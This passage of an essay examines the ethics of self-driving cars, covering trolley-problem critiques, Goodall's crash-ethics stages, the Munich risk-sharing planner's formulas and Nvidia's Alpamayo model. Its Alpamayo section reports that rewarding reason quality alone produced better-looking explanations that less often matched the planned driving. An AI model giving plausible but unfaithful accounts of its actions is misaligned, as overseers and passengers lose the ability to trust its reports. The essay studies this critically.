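- **That both collisions are certain.** Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, point out that neither the car's path nor the pedestrians' reactions can be known for sure. A pedestrian who jumps back in time ends the dilemma.
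- **Who the people are.** A camera may distinguish a child from an adult, but no picture shows that someone is a criminal. The Cruise car braked without recognising the woman in its lane as a person.
- **What each collision would do.** On the website, whoever the car hits dies. In reality, the outcome depends on speed, angle and the victim's health.
- **That the steering will still work.** The car has to be so badly damaged that it can't slow down, yet able to steer accurately into the group it has chosen.

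Uncertainty about outcomes can reverse the choice of whom to spare. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) cites crash statistics showing that when two cars collide, a driver aged 70 is three times as likely to die as one aged 20. If a self-driving car had to hit one of two other vehicles and was programmed only to minimise expected deaths, it would therefore hit the younger driver's. Most Moral Machine visitors would have spared the younger driver, but they were choosing between certain deaths.

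Visitors also had plenty of time to decide, since the researchers discarded only answers that took longer than 30 minutes. But a car at 50 km/h reaches a person 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. The Cruise software needed half a second just to start braking, and it wasn't comparing the woman with anybody else.

If the brakes do work, a car can often do the least harm by braking in a straight line, because its tyres have limited grip to share between braking and steering. Suppose a car at 50 km/h has one person 10 metres ahead and another in the next lane. If it brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², it hits the first person at about 21 km/h. If it uses all its grip to move two metres sideways, it just misses the first person but hits the second at almost 50 km/h, with nearly six times the energy.

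Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice, given how little the car will know. "Always" may be too strong. A car that starts braking at 100 km/h with 20 metres to go is still doing more than 75 km/h on impact, which would probably kill anyone it hit. If there were five people ahead and one to the side, the number of people in each path would matter again. But groups of pedestrians are rare on roads that fast.

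A rule to brake hard and stay in the lane therefore covers most of these cases, and many people seem to want it. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which participants preferred this as the default even when it didn't produce the best outcome.

### Whether the dilemma says anything about driving

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the dilemma misdescribes how a car decides. The bystander beside the tram track makes one choice and knows what will follow, whereas a self-driving car makes a long series of choices, always with uncertain information about its surroundings. Roff expects such cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the car assigns probabilities to possible states of the road, such as an 80% chance that a pedestrian has seen the car. It picks the action with the best expected result, counting later consequences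 as well as immediate ones. Then it takes new sensor readings, revises the probabilities and chooses again.

Not every self-driving car uses this method, but they all choose repeatedly under uncertainty, so her description holds. It also draws attention to earlier decisions. If the car that detected a person 10 metres ahead had been travelling at 30 km/h, it could have stopped in about half that distance. The car made the decision that mattered, how fast to approach, before anyone was in danger. A driver with common sense avoids the dilemma by slowing down beside a row of parked vans.

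*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that critics can't dismiss the dilemma just because it is unrealistic. They have to identify a difference that stops conclusions about trolley cases from applying to real crashes. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends the cases as a way to isolate the questions of whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. An engineer who weights one person's risk against another's has to take some position on whether numbers matter, even if no crash ever looks like the thought experiment.

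Goodall's own example includes the uncertainty that Roff finds missing. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past in case the bus swings back. Goodall suggests that the car score each option like this:

expected harm = sum of (severity of each possible outcome × its probability)

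Suppose a severe crash counts as 50 points of harm to the people in each vehicle involved, and a moderate one as 20. Driving off the bridge is a severe crash for the car alone, so it scores 50. Hitting the bus head-on is a moderate crash for both vehicles, so it scores 40. Squeezing past has a 10% chance of avoiding any crash and a 90% chance of a severe one for both, so it scores 90. The car hits the bus because that option has the lowest score. But if the bus is full and the engineers triple the harm to the people in it, the head-on crash scores 80, and the car drives off the bridge with its own passengers instead.

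Better sensors would make the probabilities more accurate, but they can't determine how much a bus passenger should count. Lin is right that someone has to decide this, and simplified cases help because they leave out everything else. A planning algorithm from Munich applies similar arithmetic to ordinary driving, distributing small risks instead of choosing victims.

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) names three differences between the trolley problem and programming a car, which concern uncertainty, responsibility and how the decision is made. Discussions of the trolley problem usually set responsibility aside, but companies, courts and victims' families can't. A bystander also has to act on the spot, while the people who program a car decide long beforehand, can consult each other and are setting a policy for many cars. Goodall makes a similar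 point, that logic written months or years ago determines how the car will crash.

This difference is important, but it helps the defenders in one respect. Designers have as much time to decide as visitors to the Moral Machine website, so it is reasonable to ask them for a considered answer. According to Lin, that time also makes designers more responsible for bad outcomes than a driver who has to react at once.

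The unavoidable crash is also a poor example of a car reflecting for itself. Because the dilemma stipulates who will die in each case, a rule such as "save the larger number" gives the answer immediately. Working out whether a real situation fits the rule is much harder and takes knowledge of how people and objects move. A car with one second left has no time to question the rule as well.

Roff also objects that a car that learns from rewards would have to practise trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times, and that engineers would first have to specify the right answer, on which philosophers don't agree. She adds that a survey shows only what people think, which may differ from what is right. Both points are true, but they apply equally to everyday driving, where engineers have to decide how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth without a consensus among philosophers.

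In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objected, as Gibea and Uszkai summarise him, that trolley cases treat the design of cars as a purely moral problem when it also needs political agreement and law. He also objected that the cases suit only top-down design, in which people write principles for the car to apply. The political objection is stronger against philosophers than against Awad and colleagues, who ran their survey because they thought engineers and ethicists shouldn't decide alone. However, visitors to the survey's website are mostly young men, and their answers can't replace the decisions of a legislature. The objection about design is weaker than it looks, because engineers who train a car on examples write fewer principles but still choose what to reward, and a hypothetical case can show what the car has learned.

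*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the cases against four arguments, one of which is that they won't happen. Awad and colleagues think society must agree on an answer however rare the cases are, though they admit that nobody knows how often they happen. Drivers who die can't report a dilemma, and survivors may not have noticed one. Seeking agreement is reasonable, but rarity should affect how much effort the problem gets. None of the Cruise and Waymo failures described earlier required the car to choose between victims. Better answers to the Moral Machine would not have kept a car out of the flood or stopped one from passing the school bus.

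### What people do with one second to choose

Human drivers are an obvious standard of comparison, and researchers can test them safely in virtual reality. In a 2017 study, Sütfeld and colleagues had 105 people steer a simulated car along a two-lane road. A randomly chosen object, animal or person appeared in each lane, and the driver had to hit one of the two. Drivers had four seconds to choose in some trials and only one second in others. A scale that gave each kind of obstacle a single value predicted the choices well, but people chose less consistently when they had only one second.

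A later comparison, *How does the method change what we measure?*, ran two experiments with six versions of such a test. The versions differed in whether they used virtual reality, how abstract they were and whether they had a time limit. People made broadly similar choices in all of them. The two findings are compatible if time pressure makes individual choices more erratic without changing what people prefer on average.

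People hardly reflect when they make these choices. With one second in the simulator, a person can barely recognise the two obstacles and turn the wheel, so the choice has to come from reflexes and values they already hold, much as a car applies weights set before the journey. With four seconds, they can notice that one obstacle is a child, but they probably can't consider whether that should matter.

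Sütfeld and colleagues argued that moral judgement depends on context, and that cars should therefore match the judgements people make in the same context. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects to this approach. One difficulty is that people in a panic may not do what they think is right. Goodall gives the example of a driver who pushes another vehicle into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision. A car trained on such reactions would learn to do the same, though hardly anyone would defend it afterwards. People are also inconsistent under time pressure, which is another reason to prefer the judgements they make calmly, and a computer can apply those in an instant.

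### Goodall's three stages

Goodall proposed a three-stage plan for this in 2014, when the software for most of it didn't exist. Each stage keeps what came before it.

The first stage consists of rules that most people accept: injury is better than death, damage to property is better than injury, and vulnerable road users get priority. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and car developers would agree on them openly, partly so that no company could secretly favour its own passengers. When two options would cause similar injuries, the car would use a numerical safety measure to choose between them. If the rules conflicted or didn't cover a situation, the car would brake and try to avoid a collision.

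Goodall didn't think rules could be enough. Read literally, a rule against harming people would forbid sudden braking, because it can cause whiplash. A car programmed to minimise harm, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. This would penalise that rider for being careful.

In the second stage, the car learns from human judgements. People would watch simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes and rate how ethical each possible action was, with no time limit. A neural network would learn from these ratings how to handle cases the rules didn't cover, but the rules would still limit its choices. Noothigattu and colleagues have since tried something similar, as Holstein and colleagues mention, using the Moral Machine answers to build a decision-making algorithm. It predicts how the website's visitors would vote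 on a new dilemma and combines the predicted votes. Others have put the Moral Machine dilemmas to language models.

A network like this could handle the motorcyclists without a rule about helmets, if enough people had scored similar cases. It would also learn the scorers' blind spots, and Goodall warns that training on too narrow a set of cases could teach it morals that nobody intended. Although it would go beyond written rules, it would still be applying a learned habit, because only the people who scored the crashes would have reflected on them.

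In the third stage, the car explains its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall wanted this because engineers can't correct a network's mistake without knowing why it happened. He suggested extracting rules from the network and translating them into sentences, but acknowledged that some decisions would not fit any rule accurately. In those cases, the car could give a clear but incorrect explanation of its decision, and engineers who relied on it might repair the wrong fault.

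## The Munich planner: sharing out risk by formula

Goodall's calculation on the bridge begins when a crash is already likely. A planner can do similar arithmetic throughout a drive, because a car's position on the road affects who would be hurt if something went wrong. Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist on its right and an empty lorry parked on its left. Moving left makes the cyclist safer but increases the occupant's risk of hitting the lorry. Every path through the gap divides the risk between the cyclist and the occupant, even if the engineers never thought about it.

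*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that deliberately divides risk. The three built it at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which announced it as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making an either/or choice, as in the crash dilemma (TUM, 2023). Geisslinger (2024) developed it further in a doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*.

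### Four steps, ten times a second

The planner repeats the same cycle every tenth of a second:

1. It generates a set of trajectories for the next two seconds, with different speeds and sideways positions, and calculates the risk that each one creates for each road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
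3. It takes the best level that contains any trajectories and calculates a cost for each of them.
4. It starts to carry out the one with the lowest cost, then begins again with new data.

The planner defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The planner estimates the probability of a collision by calculating how much of that spread the car's outline would cover. The risk changes along a trajectory, so the planner keeps the highest value for each road user.

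The calculation leaves out other kinds of uncertainty, such as whether the sensors have located a cyclist correctly. Geisslinger also points out that the spread can extend past the edge of the road, where no car could drive, so the planner somewhat underestimates the chance of a collision on the road.

### How much harm a collision would do

The harm estimate starts from how much a collision would change each party's speed. If road users A and B collide,

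speed change of A = closing speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)

closing speed = √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where v_A and v_B are their speeds and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kilograms and travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 18 km/h, who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle. The closing speed is 32 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by only 2.

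An S-shaped curve then turns the speed change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × speed change − c_area))

The team fitted the constants to American crash records. The last constant, c_area, depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact, and pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve because they have no bodywork around them. The score is the estimated probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. In the records, impacts on the driver's side did more harm than impacts on the passenger side, because there is always somebody in the driver's seat. The team made the curve symmetrical so that the planner wouldn't treat front passengers as less vulnerable than drivers.

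The score ignores age, sex and other personal traits. Geisslinger and colleagues also chose not to decide whether death is always worse than a life-long injury. Fast impacts still score higher than slow ones, but a crash certain to break someone's thigh would score the same as one certain to kill them. Most people accept that injury is better than death, and Goodall's first stage started from that rule, but this scale can't fully express it.

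### Four terms in one sum

For valid trajectories, the planner adds up costs for risk, lost time and discomfort. The cost for risk has four terms:

- Total risk is the average of all the road users' risks. Minimising it is a utilitarian aim.
- Inequality is the average difference in risk between every possible pair of road users.
- Worst harm is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on that trajectory, however unlikely, raised to a power γ. It is based on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off.
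- Responsibility is a deduction. If a road user is partly responsible for a danger, part of that person's risk no longer counts in the total.

With a weight w for each of the first three, the formula is:

risk cost = w_B × total risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × (worst harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility / number of road users

The preprint misprints this equation, repeating the total-risk term where the responsibility term belongs. As printed, the two terms would cancel out, but the text makes the intended term clear. The preprint also doesn't divide the deduction by the number of road users, a step that Geisslinger's dissertation adds. Without that division, if there were two road users and one was 60% responsible, the planner would subtract more of that person's risk than it had added. It could then lower this part of the cost by putting that person in more danger.

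To see how the terms work together, take the gap between the lorry and the cyclist again. Hitting the lorry would do the occupant a harm of 0.1, and hitting the cyclist would do the cyclist a harm of 0.5. On trajectory A, the chance of hitting the lorry is 1% and the chance of hitting the cyclist is 2%. Trajectory B runs closer to the lorry, which makes the chances 4% and 1%. The occupant's risk is therefore 0.001 on A and 0.004 on B, while the cyclist's is 0.010 on A and 0.005 on B. With all the weights and γ set to 1, and no responsibility term, the costs are:

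| Term | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.0055 | 0.0045 |
| Inequality | 0.0090 | 0.0010 |
| Worst harm | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Risk cost | 0.5145 | 0.5055 |

The planner chooses B. A selfish planner, which counts only the occupant's risk, would choose A. B makes a collision more likely overall, at about 5% against 3% for A, but the more likely collision is less harmful.

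The worst-harm term makes up almost all of both costs because it ignores how unlikely the collision is. If the harm from hitting the cyclist on trajectory B were 0.51, B's cost would be about 0.516 and the planner would switch to A, nearly doubling the cyclist's risk to avoid a tiny difference in harm. The power γ is meant to prevent this. If γ were 8, the worst-harm term would be about 0.004 for A and 0.005 for B, and the planner would still choose B. Geisslinger set γ by experiment so that the term would be in a similar range to the others.

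Geisslinger uses invented choices to explain why a single term wouldn't be enough. A planner that minimised only total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm rather than give two people a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6. A planner that considered only equality would choose certain, maximum harm for both people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them. Adding the terms together lets each offset the others, whereas in a rulebook the top-ranked rule always takes priority.

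In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich team for taking some of these principles out of context and for combining principles that can directly oppose each other. The first criticism has some merit, since Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and it isn't obvious that a principle for those should also determine how far a car keeps from a cyclist. The second is weaker, because the team combined the principles for the very reason that they conflict.

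### A limit on acceptable risk

In the second step of the cycle, the planner checks which feasible trajectories keep the risk below the maximum acceptable level. If any do, it must choose from those, even if others are faster or more comfortable. If none do, it ignores time and comfort and compares trajectories by risk cost alone.

Geisslinger demonstrates this with a simulated car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. The planner penalises lost time, so the further the car falls below its target speed, the more the calculation favours overtaking. The car overtakes when there is no risk limit but stays behind the scooter when the limit is one ten-millionth, even though it has no rule about overtaking or safe distances.

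This seems to solve the problem of the cyclist and the double yellow line, because the car would pass when it was safe enough, without needing a list of exceptions. But overtaking that cyclist takes more than four seconds and the planner predicts only two seconds ahead, so the car could pull out before the planner had accounted for meeting an oncoming car. Geisslinger found that predicting one second ahead was too short for judging an overtaking manoeuvre, and that going beyond two seconds brought no significant improvement in early experiments. Those experiments may not have included many long manoeuvres on the wrong side of the road.

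The planner also counts only the road users it has detected. Just before the top of a hill, the oncoming lane looks empty, so overtaking there adds little or no risk to the sum. A child hidden by a parked van adds nothing to it. A human driver uses physical common sense to allow for people who might be there, but the formula leaves them out, so it can't share out risk fairly to them.

Somebody also has to choose the risk limit. Geisslinger and colleagues note that societies already do this indirectly, for example when they set speed limits. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) makes a first attempt to derive a number by comparing self-driving cars with other forms of transport. It borrows its method from drug approval, where regulators weigh risks against benefits.

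### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

The Munich team tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. Some are recordings of real traffic in places such as the United States, Europe and China, and others are hand-made and deliberately dangerous. The team compared its ethical planner with a selfish planner and with a standard one that ignores risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than the selfish planner did, while the risk to its own car was similar.

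That comparison gave all the principles equal weight only as an illustration. For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey of 247 people, with nine questions about two anonymous people at risk. In one question, the first option gives Person 1 an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves Person 2 safe. The second gives Person 1 a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and Person 2 a 20% chance of the maximum harm. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the choice depends on whether someone cares more about equality or about avoiding the worst harm.

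The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for worst harm and 0.12 for equality. The three principles could account for all nine answers from about 81% of the participants, compared with 7% if people had answered at random, so they seem to capture much of what people care about. But four fifths of the participants were men, and most were young. Their answers also varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus.

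With these weights, the simulated collisions produced the following harm:

| Total harm in 2,000 scenarios | Ethical planner | Selfish planner | Standard planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self-driving car | 9.48 | 8.97 | 12.30 |
| Vulnerable road users | 1.50 | 3.41 | 7.75 |
| Other vehicles | 4.23 | 3.16 | 8.63 |
| Total | 15.21 | 15.54 | 28.68 |

Each harm score is a probability of serious injury, so the totals are roughly the expected number of serious injuries. Even the selfish planner cut the total by almost half, so considering risk at all made the biggest difference. The ethical planner caused only slightly less harm overall than the selfish one, but it more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users.

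Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car, but harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the increase for the car itself. That may still be fair, because their vehicles' bodywork protects them, but they didn't choose the planner and the self-driving car's owner might have.

Other planners each used only one principle. The one that minimised total risk led to the least harm overall, at 14.9. The one that used only equality protected vulnerable road users best but raised the harm to the self-driving car to 14.74. The one that considered only the worst harm did almost as badly as a planner that ignored risk, with a total harm of 27.91.

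These numbers come from few accidents, so small differences between them mean little. The simulated traffic also follows fixed paths and never reacts to the self-driving car. If the car slows down, the vehicle behind may drive into it, whereas a real driver would usually brake. This probably explains why a lower limit on acceptable risk did not always reduce harm. Lowering the maximum step by step to one in 100,000 reduced the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73.

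Because the other vehicles couldn't react, the self-driving car was always responsible for avoiding a collision. The team therefore had to leave out the responsibility term, so the simulation didn't test the most contentious part of the formula.

### Whether the calculation is reflection

When there is a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other, the planner calculates what to do from their positions, speeds and masses, and recalculates a moment later. It has no response written in advance for that situation. In that respect it comes close to Moor's explicit ethical agent, which applies general principles to the facts of a case. But people chose the principles, the weights and the limit before the drive, so the planner is still applying pre-programmed rules to new facts.

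The moral part of the calculation takes almost no time. In a prototype running on a laptop, considering risk and responsibility added 1.6 milliseconds for each trajectory, and calculating the ethical cost took only about a thousandth of that. Most of the rest went on collision probabilities, harm and obstacles such as the road's edge. With 100 trajectories and five other road users, a full cycle would take nearly 0.4 seconds, but the planner should finish in 0.1. Geisslinger expected faster code and parallel processing to solve this, but had not yet run the planner on a real car.

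So the planner fails to reflect on its weights because it can't detect when they have led to a bad answer, not because it lacks time. Suppose the car between the lorry and the cyclist has a third option, C, which helps nobody. It leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.010, as on A, and raises the occupant's from 0.001 to 0.010. With equal weights, C's total-risk and inequality terms add up to 0.0100, compared with 0.0145 for A, and the worst harm is the same. If A and C were the only choices, the planner would choose C, increasing its occupant's risk just to make the two risks equal.

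Philosophers call this levelling down, a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The survey's weights avoid it here because equality counts for much less than total risk. An engineer who knew about the problem could rule it out in advance, but someone who had never heard of it would still see that C was pointless and set the principle aside for that case.

### The pedestrian who is running for his life

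Geisslinger and colleagues give a harder example. One pedestrian runs into the road out of carelessness, and another because someone is chasing him and he fears for his life. They concede that the two differ morally and that a planner has only limited information to tell them apart.

The planner judges responsibility mainly by traffic rules. It calculates the area that each road user could reach without breaking those rules. If a possible collision lies outside a pedestrian's area, the pedestrian counts as responsible for it. The planner also assigns some responsibility to motor vehicles because they are heavy, and to drivers who could have avoided a collision, such as one who runs into the car in front. The team left open how much each violation should count.

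The amount of responsibility assigned to a pedestrian can decide what the car does. Suppose a pedestrian runs out against a red signal, and staying on course creates a risk of 0.002 for the occupant and 0.007 for the pedestrian. Swerving towards a wall changes these to 0.006 and 0.001, and the worst harm is the same either way. With equal weights, average risk and inequality add up to 0.0095 for staying and 0.0085 for swerving, so the car swerves. If engineers have set the responsibility for crossing on red at 0.5, only half of the pedestrian's risk counts towards the average. The sums become 0.00775 and 0.00825, so the car stays on course, whether the pedestrian was looking at a phone or fleeing an attacker.

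In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen explains why the two cases differ. People are responsible for a danger if they voluntarily do something that they could foresee would create it, unless every alternative would have required an unreasonable sacrifice. The man running from an attacker could have been killed if he had stayed on the pavement.

Kauppinen nevertheless thinks responsibility should count. In Kauppinen's example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a lorry. The driver can't stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen argues that it would be wrong to endanger Sven to save the three, because their recklessness created the danger. If all four faced the same risk and harm, and the driver's own risk didn't count, the Munich formula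 would keep the lorry off the footpath only if the students' responsibility was above two thirds, so at 0.6 it would steer the lorry towards Sven.

The Munich team also has a practical argument for the term. Pedestrians who know that self-driving cars always stop might start stepping out in front of them, and counting responsibility could discourage this. The effect seems likely to be small, since most people will just see that the car brakes, and few will know how much weight its software gives to their safety.

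According to Kauppinen, people are better than AI systems at making quick judgements of responsibility that depend on context. This gives some reason to keep AI-guided vehicles out of places where they would often have to deal with people, but it has to be weighed against the accidents they would prevent. People's advantage is probably small when a pedestrian is a second away, because a driver barely has time to see that somebody is there. It is larger when the driver has already noticed two men running along the pavement, one of them looking back over his shoulder. Understanding that scene before the first man reaches the kerb takes social common sense.

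Until a car can do that, it would be safer to keep the deduction very small or leave it out. The fleeing man and the careless one would then both count in full. Sven would lose some protection, but cases like his are rare, and a mistaken guess about responsibility would put more risk on someone who had done nothing wrong.

### A planner that considers how others see the car

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the self-driving car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, it calculates a low risk because its sensors show enough room. But the other driver didn't see the car coming and knows much less about what it will do next.

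They add that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This claim is too strong, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car's occupant very different scores for the same impact. They are right about the difference in uncertainty.

Their own planner can minimise any of three costs, which it calculates over the next two seconds:

- The egoistic cost is the average risk that the other road users pose to the car.
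- The altruistic cost is the average risk that the car poses to each of them, estimated from their point of view.
- The collective cost is the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

The planner balances the chosen cost against keeping to its route and target speed. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, most at T-junctions and the rest on a motorway or where lanes merge. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, assuming low, moderate and then high uncertainty about the car's next move.

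Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for its own car and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put its own car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic planner went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited for it to pass.

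These percentages are for calculated risk, not injuries. The collective planner was designed to minimise the same quantity that the test measured, so its good result is unsurprising. As in the Munich simulation, the other vehicles didn't react to the car.

In one merging scenario with the collective cost, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers were assumed to predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were assumed to be less certain. Tolksdorf and colleagues call this "a form of self-reflection", because the car takes into account how predictable its plan is to others.

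A good driver does something similar. Someone who realises that a lorry driver can't see them will hang back or give the driver time to notice them. A car with this social common sense would cause fewer surprises.

In the experiment, however, the researchers supplied that knowledge instead of having the simulated car work it out from the scene. They set the level of uncertainty by hand because, they say, models that predict a car's movements from other people's viewpoints are still at an early stage. The car responded sensibly when the level was set high. But every road user in a scenario had the same level, so a driver with the car in a blind spot was as uncertain about it as a driver with a clear view. The planner therefore couldn't have handled the example that motivated the study.

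Even a car that could work it out would still be reflecting on how it appeared to others, not on what it owed them. The collective cost gives equal weight to the risk the car faces and the average risk it imposes. A car with a child on board, or one driving past a school, might have reason to choose another balance, but in this planner the researchers set the balance before each simulation began.

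## Alpamayo: a driving model that writes down its reasons

The Munich planner can justify a path only with its sums. The chip company Nvidia has built a family of driving models called Alpamayo that write a short reason, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", before they choose a path. Anyone can judge whether that is a good reason, but a car could write a sensible sentence and steer for some other reason. Moor's test of machine ethics and Goodall's self-explaining crash software both depend on faithful reasoning, meaning stated reasoning that produced the action.

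### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images, produces text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version. Suppose the car comes up behind a lorry that is blocking half of its lane:

1. An encoder turns each camera image into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. One image becomes about 160 of them.
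2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason processes these tokens together with the car's recent movements. Nvidia had already trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about images, to give it some physical common sense.
3. The model writes its reason one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
4. A second, smaller network produces the trajectory. It starts from random values for acceleration and steering and refines them in five to ten steps, until they form a smooth path for the next 6.4 seconds.

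The second network has access to both the written reason and what the first model extracted from the images. The design doesn't force it to follow the sentence about the lorry, so it could ignore the sentence and respond to the lorry directly.

Waymo's vision-language model only sends hints to a faster system, but Alpamayo-R1 has to write a sentence of reasoning before it produces each trajectory, even on an empty road. Nvidia suggests that a later model might write reasons only when a situation is dangerous or unclear.

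### Teaching a car to give causes

Nvidia had 80,000 hours of recorded driving from 25 countries, but recordings show what drivers did, not why. Existing collections of written explanations weren't much help. Some of the explanations contained phrases like "be cautious" with no specific action, and others mentioned sunny weather that had nothing to do with the decision. Some explained a decision by events later in the video, which the driver couldn't have known about.

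Nvidia therefore built its own dataset, Chain of Causation, with 700,000 clips labeled with reasons for the driver's decisions. An annotator first watches only the two seconds before a decision and marks anything that might have influenced it. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks what the driver did from a fixed list, and writes a sentence linking that decision to the causes already marked. Large models such as GPT-5 labeled most of the clips using a similar procedure, and people were to label or check roughly a tenth.

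The fixed list of decisions includes stopping and staying stopped where school bus rules require it, and making an "out-of-lane nudge", which means briefly crossing the lane line to get around a blockage. Annotators also discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving. When they choose whether to keep a clip of a car crossing a double yellow line, they help decide what the model will do when a parked van blocks its lane, even though nobody has written a rule for that situation.

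These sentences give causes but not how the driver weighed them. "Slow down for the cyclist" leaves out how many seconds of delay the cyclist's safety is worth. The Munich formula at least has explicit weights, so on that point even a perfectly faithful sentence from Alpamayo would explain less.

Training has three stages. The model first learns to predict trajectories, then to imitate written reasons along with the driving. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, it produces several answers for the same scene, and training favours those that score best. For one part of the score, a large reasoning model grades the written reason from 0 to 5 against a reference. For another, a simple program checks whether the reason and the trajectory describe the same manoeuvre. The rest of the score penalises collisions, jerky driving and departures from what the human driver did.

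Nvidia added these rewards one at a time to a small version of the model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network:

| Training | Grade for the reason | Reason matches trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| With a reward for matching as well | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
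| With a reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the reasons looked much better but matched the driving less often. A passenger reading them would have trusted the car more, with less justification. The second reward fixed most of the mismatch, but about one sentence in six still described a different manoeuvre from the one the model had planned.

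### What the reasons improved

To test whether reasons help, Nvidia trained the same model on the same clips with and without them. Each version then proposed six trajectories, and Nvidia measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's path. In difficult situations, reasons reduced the average distance over about six seconds from 0.99 metres to 0.87 metres, an improvement of 12%. On more ordinary clips, the improvement was about 5%. Reasons plausibly help most in rare situations because the model has the fewest examples to copy there.

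About half of that gain came from putting the manoeuvre into words, without giving a reason for it. A third version, which wrote only the names of simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate", reached 0.93 metres.

Closeness to a human's path is also an imperfect measure of good driving, since there may be several safe ways past a lorry. Nvidia let both versions drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, and the share with a close encounter fell from 4% to 3%. Nvidia reports the second change as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to about one scene in 75, and the margins of error are two to three percentage points. The distance driven between incidents hardly changed once Nvidia left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault. There is fairly good evidence that writing down reasons helps the car stay on the road, but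 little evidence that it protects other people.

Nvidia also had the model drive a test car through city streets, and no human had to take over. This shows the model can drive, but not how much its written reasons contributed, because the test included no comparison with a version that doesn't write them.

### How many metres a sentence costs

Nvidia gives Alpamayo-R1's latency as 99 milliseconds and says road tests confirmed real-time performance. In the detailed timings, which come from a workstation graphics card, writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds.

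Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, measured a much longer time for the newer Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, and then found ways to shorten it:

| Model | Latency | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia's figure | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 ms | 10.0 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 151 ms | 2.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 on a Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 52 m |
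| The same with FlashDrive | 944 ms | 13 m |

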